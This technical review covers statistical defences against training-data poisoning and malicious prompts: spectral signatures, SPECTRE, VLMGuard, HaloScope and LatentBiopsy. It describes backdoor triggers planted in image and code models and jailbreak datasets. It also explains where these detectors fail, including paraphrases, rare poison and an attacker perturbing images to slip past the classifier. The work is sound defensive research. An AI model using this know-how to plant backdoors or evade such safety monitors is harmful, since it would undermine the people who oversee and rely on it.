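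- **Spike:** The gap adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² = 0.0475 × 120 = 5.7 to the variance along Δ. The spread within the groups adds at most 1 in any direction.
- **Direction:** The variance along v is the largest there is, so it is at least 5.7. At most 1 of that comes from within the groups, which leaves at least 4.7 for the gap. Hence 0.0475(v·Δ)² ≥ 4.7, and the means are at least 9.95 apart along v. This puts v within about 25° of Δ.
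- **Threshold:** Measured from the overall mean, the benign centre is 0.50 away along v and the poisoned centre 9.45 away on the other side. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 5% of any distribution lies more than 4.47 standard deviations from its mean. A threshold of 4.97 is just far enough from both centres.

Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution, so the guarantee is loose. In the worst case, 5% of the benign points exceed the threshold, and about half of the flagged examples are clean. If the benign points followed a bell curve, fewer than one in 100,000 would exceed it.

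The required gap grows as poison gets rarer. At ε = 0.005 the squared gap must reach 1,200, which puts the means about 35 standard deviations apart. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.00016% of the training tokens were poisoned, and at that rate the means would have to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart. A pretraining corpus also has no class labels, so it can't be split by class into smaller sets where poison makes up a larger share.

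The lemma describes whole distributions. Its finite-sample version requires a squared gap of 10σ²/ε and on the order of d/ε examples, times a logarithmic factor. For 4,096-dimensional activations and ε = 0.05, d/ε is over 80,000, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. The theory therefore explains why the method can work on such data but does not guarantee success.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet, a standard type of image classifier. They chose four pairs of source and target classes by hand and four at random, and marked the poisoned images with a pixel, an X or an L in a random position and colour. They report results for the second-to-last residual unit (a small group of layers) because scoring images there removed the most poisoned ones on average. A defender could not choose a layer this way without knowing which images are poisoned, but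 many of the later layers also worked.

The top singular values rose as the theory predicts. Adding planes labelled as birds to the real birds raised the first singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding cars labelled as cats to the real cats raised the first from 1,017 to 1,884. The class means, whose lengths were about 79 and 89, shifted by only 6.2 and 7.3.

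These figures allow a rough check on the lemma. If each class received 500 poisoned images, the number in the paper's plots, the shifts in the mean imply that the poisoned planes lay about 68 from the birds and the poisoned cars about 81 from the cats. These gaps add variances of about 384 and 539, which exceed the largest variances in the clean classes, about 285 and 207. The squared gap was only about a quarter of what the lemma requires for the birds and half for the cats, so the method can evidently succeed even when the lemma's condition is far from met.

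In the main experiments with 500 poisoned images in a class, one round of removal left at most seven. Before removal, the backdoor worked on roughly 90 to 100% of test images with the trigger. After removal and retraining, its success rate was within a percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same error. In the hardest case, 57 of 250 planes labelled as birds survived removal. The backdoor was weaker there to begin with, and retraining still reduced its success rate from 74% to 2%. The defense can therefore work without removing every poisoned example, as long as too few remain for the network to learn the trigger.

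Poisoned examples should be harder to detect in a class with more internal variety. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pet" class and added cars labeled "pet". The method still removed every poisoned car.

### SPECTRE: whitening before scoring

Benign variance was a much bigger obstacle in later experiments. SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation), a 2021 defence, adds robust statistics to the same procedure. In most of the attacks tested in the SPECTRE paper, the direction separating poisoned from clean examples had little variance, so the top principal components showed no separation.

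The table gives their results for truck images with one altered pixel (the trigger) and the label "deer", added to 5,000 real deer images. Attack success is the share of triggered test images that the network classifies as deer. Each defence removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Attack success afterwards | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
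|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |

With 125 or 62 poisoned images, spectral signatures made the backdoor stronger because the method removed only real deer images, which raised the proportion of poisoned ones. The result with 250 poisoned images was also far worse than most results Tran and colleagues reported for that number. The two sets of experiments used different marks and classes, so success against one attack is weak evidence of success against another at the same poisoning rate.

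Whitening rescales the data so that the benign examples have equal variance in every direction. A gap between poisoned and benign examples then stands out even along a direction where the benign examples originally varied little, because larger benign variance in other directions no longer hides it.

SPECTRE follows these steps within the suspected class:

1. Centre the activations and project them onto their top k singular vectors, the columns of U.
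2. Estimate the benign mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the projected data with robust estimators.
3. Whiten each point: h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(Uᵀh − μ̂).
4. Score the whitened points and remove those with the highest scores.
5. Retrain on the rest.

Step 1 is necessary because the guarantee for robust covariance estimation in d dimensions requires on the order of d²/ε² examples. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, that is nearly seven billion, ignoring constants. Even 20 dimensions would need 160,000, so here too the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

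### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, a defender could score each point by its squared length or by its squared projection onto the top principal component. Squared length counts every direction equally, so noise can drown a signal confined to one or two of them. The top component alone misses a signal that extends over several. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score:

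τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ = (1/n) Σ h̃ᵢh̃ᵢᵀ is computed from all n whitened points, clean and poisoned, and ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue. The trace tr(Q) is the sum of Q's eigenvalues. The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of Σ̃ and gives more weight to those with larger eigenvalues. Q depends on how far each eigenvalue exceeds 1 because there would be no sign of poison if Σ̃ equalled the identity.

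Suppose the whitened data have variances of 5, 3 and 1 in three directions, and α = 4, the value SPECTRE uses. The exponents are 4, 2 and 0, so the weights are e⁴ ≈ 54.6, e² ≈ 7.4 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A point with coordinates (a, b, c) therefore scores about 0.87a² + 0.12b² + 0.02c². At α = 0, all three weights would be 1/3, so the score would be proportional to the point's squared length. As α grows, the score approaches a², the squared projection onto the direction with the highest variance.

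In one test with 500 poisoned images, filtering by squared length left 3 of them in the training set, filtering by the top component left 118, and filtering by the quantum entropy score left none. In another test with 62 poisoned images and three triggers, squared length left 22, while the other two scores left 5 each.

The choice of k matters at least as much as the score. If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction of the poison. If it is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, which distort the robust estimate. SPECTRE tries many values of k. For each, it removes the suspected examples, whitens all the data with the covariance of the remaining points, and computes the average quantum entropy score. It keeps the k with the highest average, because poison should stand out most when the remaining points are clean. Across the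 attacks, this removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case, compared with 76.5% and 0% when k was fixed at 20.

The same search also identified the class under attack in every experiment where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time, so the defender doesn't have to remove examples from clean classes. The defender still has to assume a poisoning rate, which SPECTRE uses to set how many examples to remove.

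SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image when the images had plausible labels, in all cases where the attack succeeded more than 10% of the time. Spectral signatures found at most 1 of the 125 poisoned images in two of the three versions of this attack. SPECTRE did worse with some other source and target classes. For one pair of classes, with 500 poisoned images and three triggers, it missed 126 of the poisoned images and the attack succeeded 58% of the time. Its developers suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined.

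Independent results are also mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applies SPECTRE to distillation, which condenses a training set into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. Its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image set. Distilled data sets may be too small for a reliable covariance estimate.

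### Choosing settings for code models

Models that write or summarise code are similarly exposed, because their training data come largely from public repositories. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on models that describe Python functions in English. The poisoned functions carried a trigger, such as a line of dead code, and a false description saying that the function loads safely from disk. With no defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

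Earlier work on code settled on scoring examples along the top 10 singular vectors instead of one. Le and colleagues compared that default with other settings across three types of trigger and three poisoning rates, for 252 combinations in total. They varied the number of singular vectors from 1 to 50, the model that supplied the activations, and the share of data removed. In their results, another setting beat the default in five of the nine scenarios, although they count six. For one type of trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, attack success after retraining was 100% with the default and 4% with the best setting. At a 10% rate, attack success for the same trigger was still 99% with the best setting.

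The number of singular vectors had the clearest effect at a poisoning rate of 1%, where settings with 10 or more left an average attack success of 11%, compared with 98% for settings with three or fewer. This fits the formula for the spike, since rarer poison adds less variance and its direction ranks lower in the spectrum. Le and colleagues also recommend few vectors at high poisoning rates, but the evidence for that is weak. At a rate of 5%, average attack success was 76% with few vectors and 82% with many, and both averages had margins of error above 10 points.

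In these experiments, recall, the share of poison removed, was also a poor guide to whether a defence worked. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the defender removes 1,500, including 900 of the poisoned ones. Recall is 90%, but the remaining data are still 1.2% poisoned, and 1% was enough for a perfect attack in the experiments. The share of the remaining data that is clean had a rank correlation of 0.76 with successful defence, compared with 0.31 for recall. Researchers can use this measure to compare methods without retraining each time, but a defender can't compute it without knowing which examples are poisoned.

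Le and colleagues then tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Using 50 singular vectors instead of 10 halved the success rates of two attacks, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%, but a third stayed at 100%. For the first attack, the remaining data was equally clean to four decimal places with either setting, so the improvement may reflect chance differences between training runs.

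### Filtering clients in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data and send updates, but not training examples, to a central server. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) adapts SPECTRE to this setting. Each client sends the average activation of its examples with the suspected label, and the server looks for outliers among these averages.

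Filtering works less well when training never stops. If a few malicious clients get past the filter in each round, their influence accumulates, which Wang and colleagues call backdoor leakage. They tested existing defences over 12,000 rounds with 3% of clients malicious. Attack success eventually approached 100% under every defence, although it rose most slowly with SPECTRE.

Their solution, shadow learning, uses two models. One trains continuously on all clients and makes most predictions. When it predicts the suspected label, a second model makes the final decision. The second model trains only on clients that pass the filter, and it stops early, before it can learn the backdoor from any malicious clients the filter missed. On a dataset of handwritten characters, this reduced attack success by 95 to 99% and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues also prove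 that the approach works with SPECTRE in a simplified setting, which they describe as the first theoretical justification for backdoor defences based on robust covariance.

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian et al., 2026) uses spectral signatures to learn what the trigger looks like. Each client combines the spectral score with clustering to select suspicious examples from its own data, then trains a small generator to imitate them. The server merges the generators and trains the finished model to give every class equal probability on the generated images. Attack success fell to as little as 3.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 91%. The method assumes that malicious clients also run the detection step honestly.

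### Measuring how visible a backdoor is

A trigger that people can't see may still be obvious in the activations. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten backdoor attacks using four image data sets and three network architectures. They compared input images with and without the trigger, tested whether triggered and benign activations form separate groups in the feature space (the activations near the network's output), and searched the parameters for channels that respond strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence on the output.

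Tajalli and colleagues ranked 76 combinations of attack, data set and poisoning rate by how visible the trigger was, using different measures for the input images and for the network's features. Within each data set, the rank correlation averaged 0.69 between input measures and 0.61 between feature measures. It averaged −0.09 between input and feature measures, so a trigger's visibility in the image barely predicts its visibility in the features. BppAttack, which makes the smallest changes to images, averaged the 15th percentile for visibility in the input but the 67th for visibility in the features.

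That result favours detectors that use activations, but some backdoors leave little trace in feature space. The correlation between feature and parameter measures was 0.42, so a defender with access to the weights may find evidence that is missing from the activations. One of the ten attacks edits a trained model directly, so there are no poisoned examples to find.

Tajalli and colleagues also tested ten defences, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, and compared the outcomes with their measurements. After they accounted for the data set and the strength of each backdoor, the outcomes of defences that use activations were most closely associated with the feature measures. No measure predicted the outcome of every defence.

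A faint trace can also mean that the backdoor failed. When Tajalli and colleagues excluded attacks with a success rate below 60%, the attack with the faintest trace in each space stayed the same, but the one in feature space had only two runs left. The feature-space rankings of two convolutional networks were similar, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation between a convolutional network and a vision transformer was only 0.35, partly because several backdoors worked poorly on the transformer.

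## Finding malicious prompts in unlabelled traffic

A company that runs a chatbot receives far more prompts than its staff can label, most of them harmless and a few malicious. Fang and colleagues use such an unlabelled mixture to train VLMGuard, their detector for models that take both images and text. VLMGuard scores prompts by their squared projection onto leading singular vectors, almost as in the spectral signatures method, and then trains a classifier using those scores. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) had already used the same two stages to detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

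### From unlabelled prompts to a classifier

VLMGuard first appeared in 2024. The version that Fang and colleagues published in 2026 has six steps:

1. Run N unlabelled prompts through the model and keep each prompt's activation hᵢ at the last token of a chosen layer.
2. Subtract the mean μ of all N activations.
3. Apply SVD and keep the top k right singular vectors v₁, …, v_k, with singular values s₁, …, s_k.
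4. Give each prompt the score (1/k) Σⱼ sⱼ(vⱼ·(hᵢ − μ))².
5. Label the prompts that score above a threshold T as malicious and the rest as benign.
6. Train a small neural network to predict these labels from the activations.

The weights sⱼ are larger for directions in which the prompts vary more. Suppose k = 2 and the singular values are 30 and 10. A prompt with projections 3 and 1 scores (30 × 9 + 10 × 1)/2 = 140, while one with projections 1 and 3 scores (30 × 1 + 10 × 9)/2 = 60. Without the weights, both would score 5. Fang and colleagues call the score variance-weighted, but a singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along its direction, so the weights differ less between directions than that name implies.

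The training loss in step 6 averages over the two sets separately, so 20 prompts labelled malicious carry the same total weight as 1,000 labelled benign. Once trained, the network replaces the projection score and adds 0.25 milliseconds per prompt. A company whose chatbot runs on a closed model can first pass prompts through a small open model and use that model's activations.

In HaloScope, each point is a question paired with the model's answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on the true labels.

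HaloScope did much worse in a later test. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 hallucination detectors on 17 data sets and four newer models. HaloScope's average AUROC on question answering ranged from 0.57 to 0.61 across the models, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for a classifier trained on labelled activations. They averaged activations over the answer's tokens and by default used the last layer, whereas HaloScope originally used the last token and worked best in the middle layers. These differences may explain some of the drop, but a defender without labels could easily make the same choices.

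### When the leading directions follow the malicious prompts

Fang and colleagues justify the score by arguing that malicious prompts are rare. If few prompts are malicious, the overall mean stays close to the benign mean, so benign prompts lie near the centre and malicious ones further out. SVD finds directions of high variance, which should therefore point towards the malicious prompts.

The claim about the mean is right, since it shifts by only εΔ. But rarity also weakens the signal that SVD has to find, because the malicious prompts add only ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. Suppose that both groups have the same covariance, that Δ is at right angles to the directions in which benign prompts vary, and that λ is the largest benign variance. The top singular vector then follows Δ only if

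ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > λ

At ε = 0.005, the squared gap must exceed about 201λ, and at ε = 0.001 about 1,001λ.

For k = 1 without the weights, a proposition in the paper's main text puts the malicious prompts' average score above the benign average by roughly (1 − ε)‖Δ‖² − C, where C is a constant. This margin grows as the malicious fraction ε shrinks, but Appendix K adds a condition that becomes harder to meet. It requires ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to be at least 2λ, where λ is the largest variance within the groups. The condition guarantees that the top singular vector lies within 45° of Δ, but at ε = 0.005 it requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least about 402λ.

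Using several directions makes the requirement easier to meet. Suppose benign activations have variance 1 along x and almost none along y, and the 0.5% of prompts that are malicious are shifted by 10 along y. The shift adds about 0.5 to the variance along y, so the top singular vector is still x, and the two groups have the same average score at k = 1. At k = 2, the score also includes the squared projection onto y, which averages about 99 for malicious prompts and nearly zero for benign ones.

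Appendix K also covers this case. Let α be the share of Δ's squared length that lies in the top k directions, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Then the average scores, again without the weights, differ by at least

(1 − 2ε)α‖Δ‖² − 2kσ²

Fang and colleagues measured α on a Qwen model. At ε = 0.005, the top three directions captured 56 to 65% of Δ, and the top ten captured 80 to 89%. With ten directions and α = 0.8, the bound is positive once the squared gap exceeds about 25σ², a far weaker requirement than 402λ. However, the bound concerns only averages, while the lemma for spectral signatures limits the number of errors on each side of a threshold.

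The measured values of α also do not show that the malicious prompts brought Δ into the leading subspace. Benign prompts might already vary a lot along the direction that separates them from harmful ones, such as topic, and many benign prompts would then get high scores too. The malicious prompts probably had some influence, because the top three directions captured more of Δ (80 to 94%) at ε = 0.05.

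### Results with few malicious prompts

Fang and colleagues built three mixtures from public data sets, each with ε close to 0.005. One combined JailBreakV, a set of jailbreaks for image-and-text models, with harmless image-captioning prompts. In the other two, the benign prompts and some of the malicious ones came from VLGuard, a safety data set. The remaining malicious prompts came from MLLMGuard, a general safety benchmark, or MSSBench, which contains requests that are unsafe in the situation shown.

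For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, for the probability that each request would lead to a harmful answer. The last three columns of the table give AUROC.

| Mixture | Benign prompts | Malicious prompts | VLMGuard on LLaVA-1.6-7B | VLMGuard on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V captions | 16,023 | 80 | 0.966 | 0.981 | 0.942 |
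| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 977 | 4 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.864 |
| VLGuard and MSSBench | 1,275 | 6 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.876 |
| Average | | | 0.930 | 0.948 | 0.894 |

On LLaVA, VLMGuard also roughly matched Guardrank, a detector that was trained on fully labelled data and averaged 0.928. Using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the result on VLGuard and MSSBench from 0.920 to 0.975.

The comparison with GPT-5.4 favours VLMGuard because VLMGuard trained on prompts from the same collections as the test, while GPT-5.4 classified each request without examples. The LLaVA result also depends on using the attention output, which Fang and colleagues chose because it scored best. With the full layer output, the average would have been 0.885, slightly below GPT-5.4.

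For VLGuard and MLLMGuard, VLMGuard on Qwen caught 74.5% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate and 33.3% at 0.1%. The 33.3% figure means little because the test contained only 558 benign prompts, and 0.1% of those is less than one prompt.

When malicious prompts were rare, performance depended on ε much as expected from the variance argument. On VLGuard and MSSBench, AUROC was 0.882 at ε = 0.001 (one malicious prompt in the mixture) and 0.967 at ε = 0.1. In another test, Fang and colleagues kept the number of malicious prompts fixed and reduced the benign prompts from 1,275 to 100, which raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.978. With six malicious prompts, this reduction lowers the squared gap needed for the top direction to follow Δ from about 214λ to 19λ.

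They suggest that defenders periodically remove benign prompts from the mixture. A defender would have to delete prompts with low scores and accept that some of them might be malicious. Deleting prompts at random would not help, because it would remove malicious prompts at the same rate as benign ones.

The results for high values of ε are harder to explain. When 90% of the mixture was malicious, AUROC was still 0.958. At that level, the overall mean lies close to the malicious mean and the factor 1 − 2ε equals −0.8, so the gap between the means should give *benign* prompts the higher scores. Some other effect must have outweighed the gap. Malicious activations may vary more than benign ones within the leading subspace, which would raise their scores at any ε. If so, the gap between the means is only part of the reason the method works.

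The number of directions, k, had a moderate effect. Fang and colleagues tried values from 1 to 15, and intermediate ones worked best. Removing the singular-value weights lowered AUROC by 2 to 4 points on Qwen. Summing the scores from all layers lowered it by 5 to 10 points, because early and late layers separate the groups poorly.

### Why paraphrases defeat the projection score

A defender could flag new prompts using the projection score alone, but the classifier had a higher AUROC in all three of Fang and colleagues' scenarios. Du and colleagues found the same for HaloScope on four data sets. Fang and colleagues also translated benign prompts into another language and back, which changed the wording but kept the meaning. The projection scores of these paraphrases rose and overlapped much more with those of malicious prompts, while the classifier kept the two groups further apart.

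The paraphrases probably score higher because the leading directions partly reflect phrasing. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes a similar failure of Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. The direction the method found tracked whether a sentence contained a negation.

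Squaring makes the problem worse, because projections of 3 and −3 both contribute 9. If malicious prompts lie on one side of the mean and unusually worded benign ones on the other, the score does not reflect that difference. The classifier can distinguish them by sign, and it can also use the residual (I − P)h, which the projection score leaves out.

However, its training labels are poor. On VLGuard and MSSBench at ε = 0.005, the threshold flagged 5 malicious prompts and 15 benign ones, and missed one malicious prompt. A classifier can still learn a good ranking from such labels. Let r be the density of malicious prompts at a point in activation space divided by the density of benign ones. If the 15 wrongly flagged prompts were a random sample of benign prompts, the same ratio for flagged and unflagged prompts would be about 0.25r + 0.75. This increases with r, so an ideal classifier trained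 on these labels would rank prompts in the same order as one trained on correct labels.

But the 15 mistakes are the benign prompts with the highest projection scores, so the classifier may learn some of the score's errors. When Fang and colleagues tried other thresholds, AUROC stayed above 0.90 even with the top 40% of the mixture flagged, which is about 512 prompts, at most six of them malicious. A classifier trained on this split mostly learns to tell high-scoring benign prompts from low-scoring ones, so much of its success must come from the projection score. It probably smooths the score more than it learns what malicious prompts have in common.

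### Unusual but benign prompts

An anomaly detector would probably mistake harmless questions from the academic benchmark MMMU for malicious prompts, because they lie further from the normal benign prompts than the malicious prompts do. Fang and colleagues added 200 MMMU questions to the VLGuard and MSSBench training mixture and another 200 to the test set. The classifier gave the MMMU test questions low scores, well below those of the malicious prompts.

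This is surprising because the mixture contained 200 MMMU questions but only about six malicious prompts. If both groups were equally far from the benign mean, the MMMU questions would add almost 30 times as much variance, so the leading directions should follow them and step 5 should label many of them malicious. Fang and colleagues show only the classifier's scores, not how many of the 200 training questions fell above the threshold. If most fell below it, the classifier was trained on MMMU questions labelled benign. The experiment tests an unusual group that is already present in the traffic, so a new kind of benign prompt could still cause false alarms.

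A direction chosen for its connection to jailbreaks gives clearer evidence. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) measures how far inputs to LLaVA-1.5-7B move along a direction from refused to successful attacks. Benign inputs from four data sets stayed near zero, while successful jailbreaks moved further than refused attacks in the middle and deep layers. Finding such a direction requires knowing which attacks succeeded, and unlabelled traffic does not include that information.

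### What the labelled examples contribute

Fang and colleagues use their 100 labelled prompts to choose the layer and k by the AUROC of the projection score, and T by the average accuracy on the two groups. They say the method requires no labelled data because the training mixture is unlabelled. But two of the mixtures contained only four and six malicious prompts, so the labelled set may well have held more malicious examples than either mixture did.

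These labels also connect the subspace to harm. SVD returns directions of high variance, whatever their cause, and the labelled prompts show at which layer and for which k malicious prompts score higher. With a similar number of labels, a defender could compute a harm direction directly, as Llorente-Saguer did with 100 prompts from each group. Fang and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained only on the 100 labelled prompts, so it is unclear how much the unlabelled traffic adds.

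An earlier method needs labels only for normal data. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SAL (Separate And Learn), which detects images of unfamiliar classes. The researchers train an image classifier on 25,000 labelled images of familiar classes and compute the gradient of its loss for each image in an unlabelled mixture. They subtract the labelled images' mean gradient from each of these gradients, then score each result by its squared projection onto the top singular vector of them all. SAL sets the score threshold so that about 95% of labelled images fall below it.

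This design also allows error bounds for the filtering step. Part of the bound on outliers mistaken for normal images is proportional to 1/(ε√n), where n is the number of labelled images. If ε fell from 0.1, the rate in the main experiments, to 0.005, keeping that part the same would require 400 times as many labelled images. At ε = 0.1, with the 100-class CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, SAL accepted 1.9% of outliers at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. The best competing method accepted 7.8%.

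### Controls for differences between data sources

Since VLMGuard's benign and malicious prompts often came from different collections, the classifier might have learned to recognise the collection. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with VLGuard alone, which contains both kinds of prompt. VLMGuard reached an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.841 for the better of two rival detectors that use activations. Source differences are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result in the two VLGuard scenarios. Fang and colleagues ran no such control for JailBreakV and the captioning prompts, which gave the highest AUROC.

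Transfer between data sets provides another check. A classifier trained on the VLGuard and MLLMGuard mixture reached 0.948 on JailBreakV and the captioning prompts, compared with 0.981 for one trained on that scenario's own mixture. The transferred classifier could not have learned the particular differences between JailBreakV and the captioning prompts, because it had never seen either collection, but jailbreaks and caption requests differ in many ways besides intent.

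The researchers also applied the method to a text-only Qwen model to test how well it works from the wording alone. AUROC on VLGuard and MSSBench fell from 0.920 to 0.797, so much of the signal comes from the images or from how the model combines them with text.

A similar confound affects one of the paper's tests against attackers. Fang and colleagues turned each malicious request into an image of black text on a white background and replaced the written prompt with a standard instruction to follow the text in the image. AUROC was 0.957, higher than for the original prompts. They describe this conversion only for malicious prompts, so a detector could have done well by recognising the format. A stronger test kept the prompts' original format but gave the attacker full access to the model and the classifier. The attacker made small changes to the images to lower the classifier's score, which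 reduced AUROC from 0.920 to 0.824.

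## Measuring distance from benign activations

A defender who doesn't trust mixed traffic can collect a few hundred prompts that staff have checked and found harmless, and build an anomaly detector from those alone. The detector can measure a new prompt's distance from them in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two prompts counts as more unusual.

### Score, orthogonal and Mahalanobis distance

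Let μ be the mean of the benign activations, u₁, …, u_k their first k principal components and λ₁, …, λ_k the variances along them. The score distance (SD) measures how unusual a point is within the benign subspace:

SD² = Σⱼ (uⱼ·(h − μ))² / λⱼ

Dividing by the variance gives less weight to shifts in directions where benign prompts vary a lot, whereas VLMGuard gives those shifts more weight.

The orthogonal distance (OD) is the length of the residual:

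OD = ‖(I − P)(h − μ)‖

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) uses the full benign covariance Σ:

MD² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance equals the score distance with every component included. It therefore covers the residual too, but scales each part of the residual by its variance.

For example, suppose benign activations in three dimensions have mean 0 and variances of 25, 4 and 0.04 along the axes. The first two axes form the benign subspace.

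| Point | SD² | SD | OD | MD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (15, 4, 0.1) | 225/25 + 16/4 = 13 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 13 + 0.01/0.04 = 13.25 |
| B = (5, 2, 1) | 25/25 + 4/4 = 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 + 1/0.04 = 27 |

Point A is more unusual by score distance, but B is more unusual by both orthogonal distance and Mahalanobis distance. B has the larger Mahalanobis distance because a distance of 1 along the third axis is five standard deviations.

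That last result depends on the smallest variance, and small variances are hard to estimate. With fewer prompts than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and Σ has no inverse. A common remedy is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix that has the same average variance. In the example the average variance is 9.68, so giving that multiple a weight of only 1% raises the third variance from 0.04 to about 0.14. The squared distances become 13.1 for A and 9.3 for B, which reverses their order.

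The orthogonal distance has a different problem with small samples. After centring, 200 prompts vary in at most 199 directions, so with k = 199 they all have a residual of zero, while new benign prompts do not. A defender therefore has to compare new residuals with those of benign prompts left out of the fit.

### The outlier map

Statisticians diagnose unusual points in robust PCA with an outlier map, which plots orthogonal distance against score distance and has a cut-off on each axis. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) explains that, for normally distributed data, squared score distances follow a chi-squared distribution and orthogonal distances raised to the power 2/3 are roughly normal. In the example, 97.5% of benign points have a score distance below about 2.7 and an orthogonal distance below about 0.45.

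*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* uses the map to distinguish four kinds of point:

| | Small score distance | Large score distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Small orthogonal distance** | Regular point | Good leverage point (A) |
| **Large orthogonal distance** | Orthogonal outlier (B) | Bad leverage point |

A good leverage point lies far from the center of the benign data, but in a direction in which that data already varies. If the leading component reflects length, a very long but otherwise ordinary document could be one. These points are called good because they can make the fitted subspace more accurate. However, *Highly robust factored principal component analysis for matrix-valued outlier accommodation* (2025) reports that a high proportion of them can distort the subspace substantially.

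An orthogonal outlier has some feature that benign prompts lack, such as a string of random characters after a normal question. Hubert and colleagues point out that these outliers look regular once projected onto the subspace, so a detector that uses only the score distance will miss them. Bad leverage points have both a large score distance and a large orthogonal distance, and they tilt the ordinary PCA subspace the most. If the supposedly clean set may contain some, the defender needs a robust fit such as ROBPCA.

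The map shows how far a point lies from the benign data but not in which direction. In an example with Italian data from *Interactive and Robust PCA Graphics with FSDA in MATLAB* (2026), Milan is a bad leverage point, and Bolzano and Syracuse are mainly orthogonal outliers. The map does not show three groups that are visible in other plots of the same data. Harmful prompts could likewise form a distinct group in activation space and still be scattered among benign ones on the map.

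### Why a plainly worded harmful request can look regular

A harmful request in ordinary language has the same grammar and length as a benign one, and often the same topic. Its activation may differ clearly along one direction and hardly at all along the others, in which case a distance measured across all directions makes that difference hard to detect.

Suppose whitened benign activations have variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and harmful activations have the same variance but a mean shifted by 5 along one direction. Projecting onto that direction separates the two groups with an AUROC above 0.999. The squared Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only about 0.58, because it averages 4,096 for benign activations and 4,121 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of about 90 within each group.

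Using fewer directions helps only if they include the one along which harmful activations shift. The AUROC is about 0.99 with ten directions that include it and 0.5 with ten that don't. Benign data can show which directions have high variance, but not which ones change when a request is harmful. The distance can also be large for harmless inputs that are unusual, as with the MMMU questions.

### LatentBiopsy

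*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, March 2026) introduced LatentBiopsy, a detector that reduces the benign data to a single direction. It requires only 200 safe prompts, which come from Alpaca-Cleaned, a collection of general instructions.

1. Record the residual stream h at the last token of each safe prompt and compute the first principal component c.
2. Compute the angle θ = arccos(h·c / ‖h‖) for each prompt.
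3. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the 200 angles.
4. Score a new prompt by the negative logarithm of the density at its angle.

The score rises with the square of the number of standard deviations between the new angle and the benign mean, so it works like a score distance with k = 1. Using an angle removes the effect of the vector's length, which tends to grow from layer to layer.

The tests covered six small models from two Qwen families. Each family had a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction. The harmful prompts were 520 direct requests from the standard AdvBench collection, and the benign ones were 520 further Alpaca prompts.

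| Model | AUROC | Mean angle, benign | Mean angle, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 0.964 | 67° | 104° |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 0.950 | 67° | 103° |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 0.952 | 67° | 103° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 0.959 | 104° | 78° |
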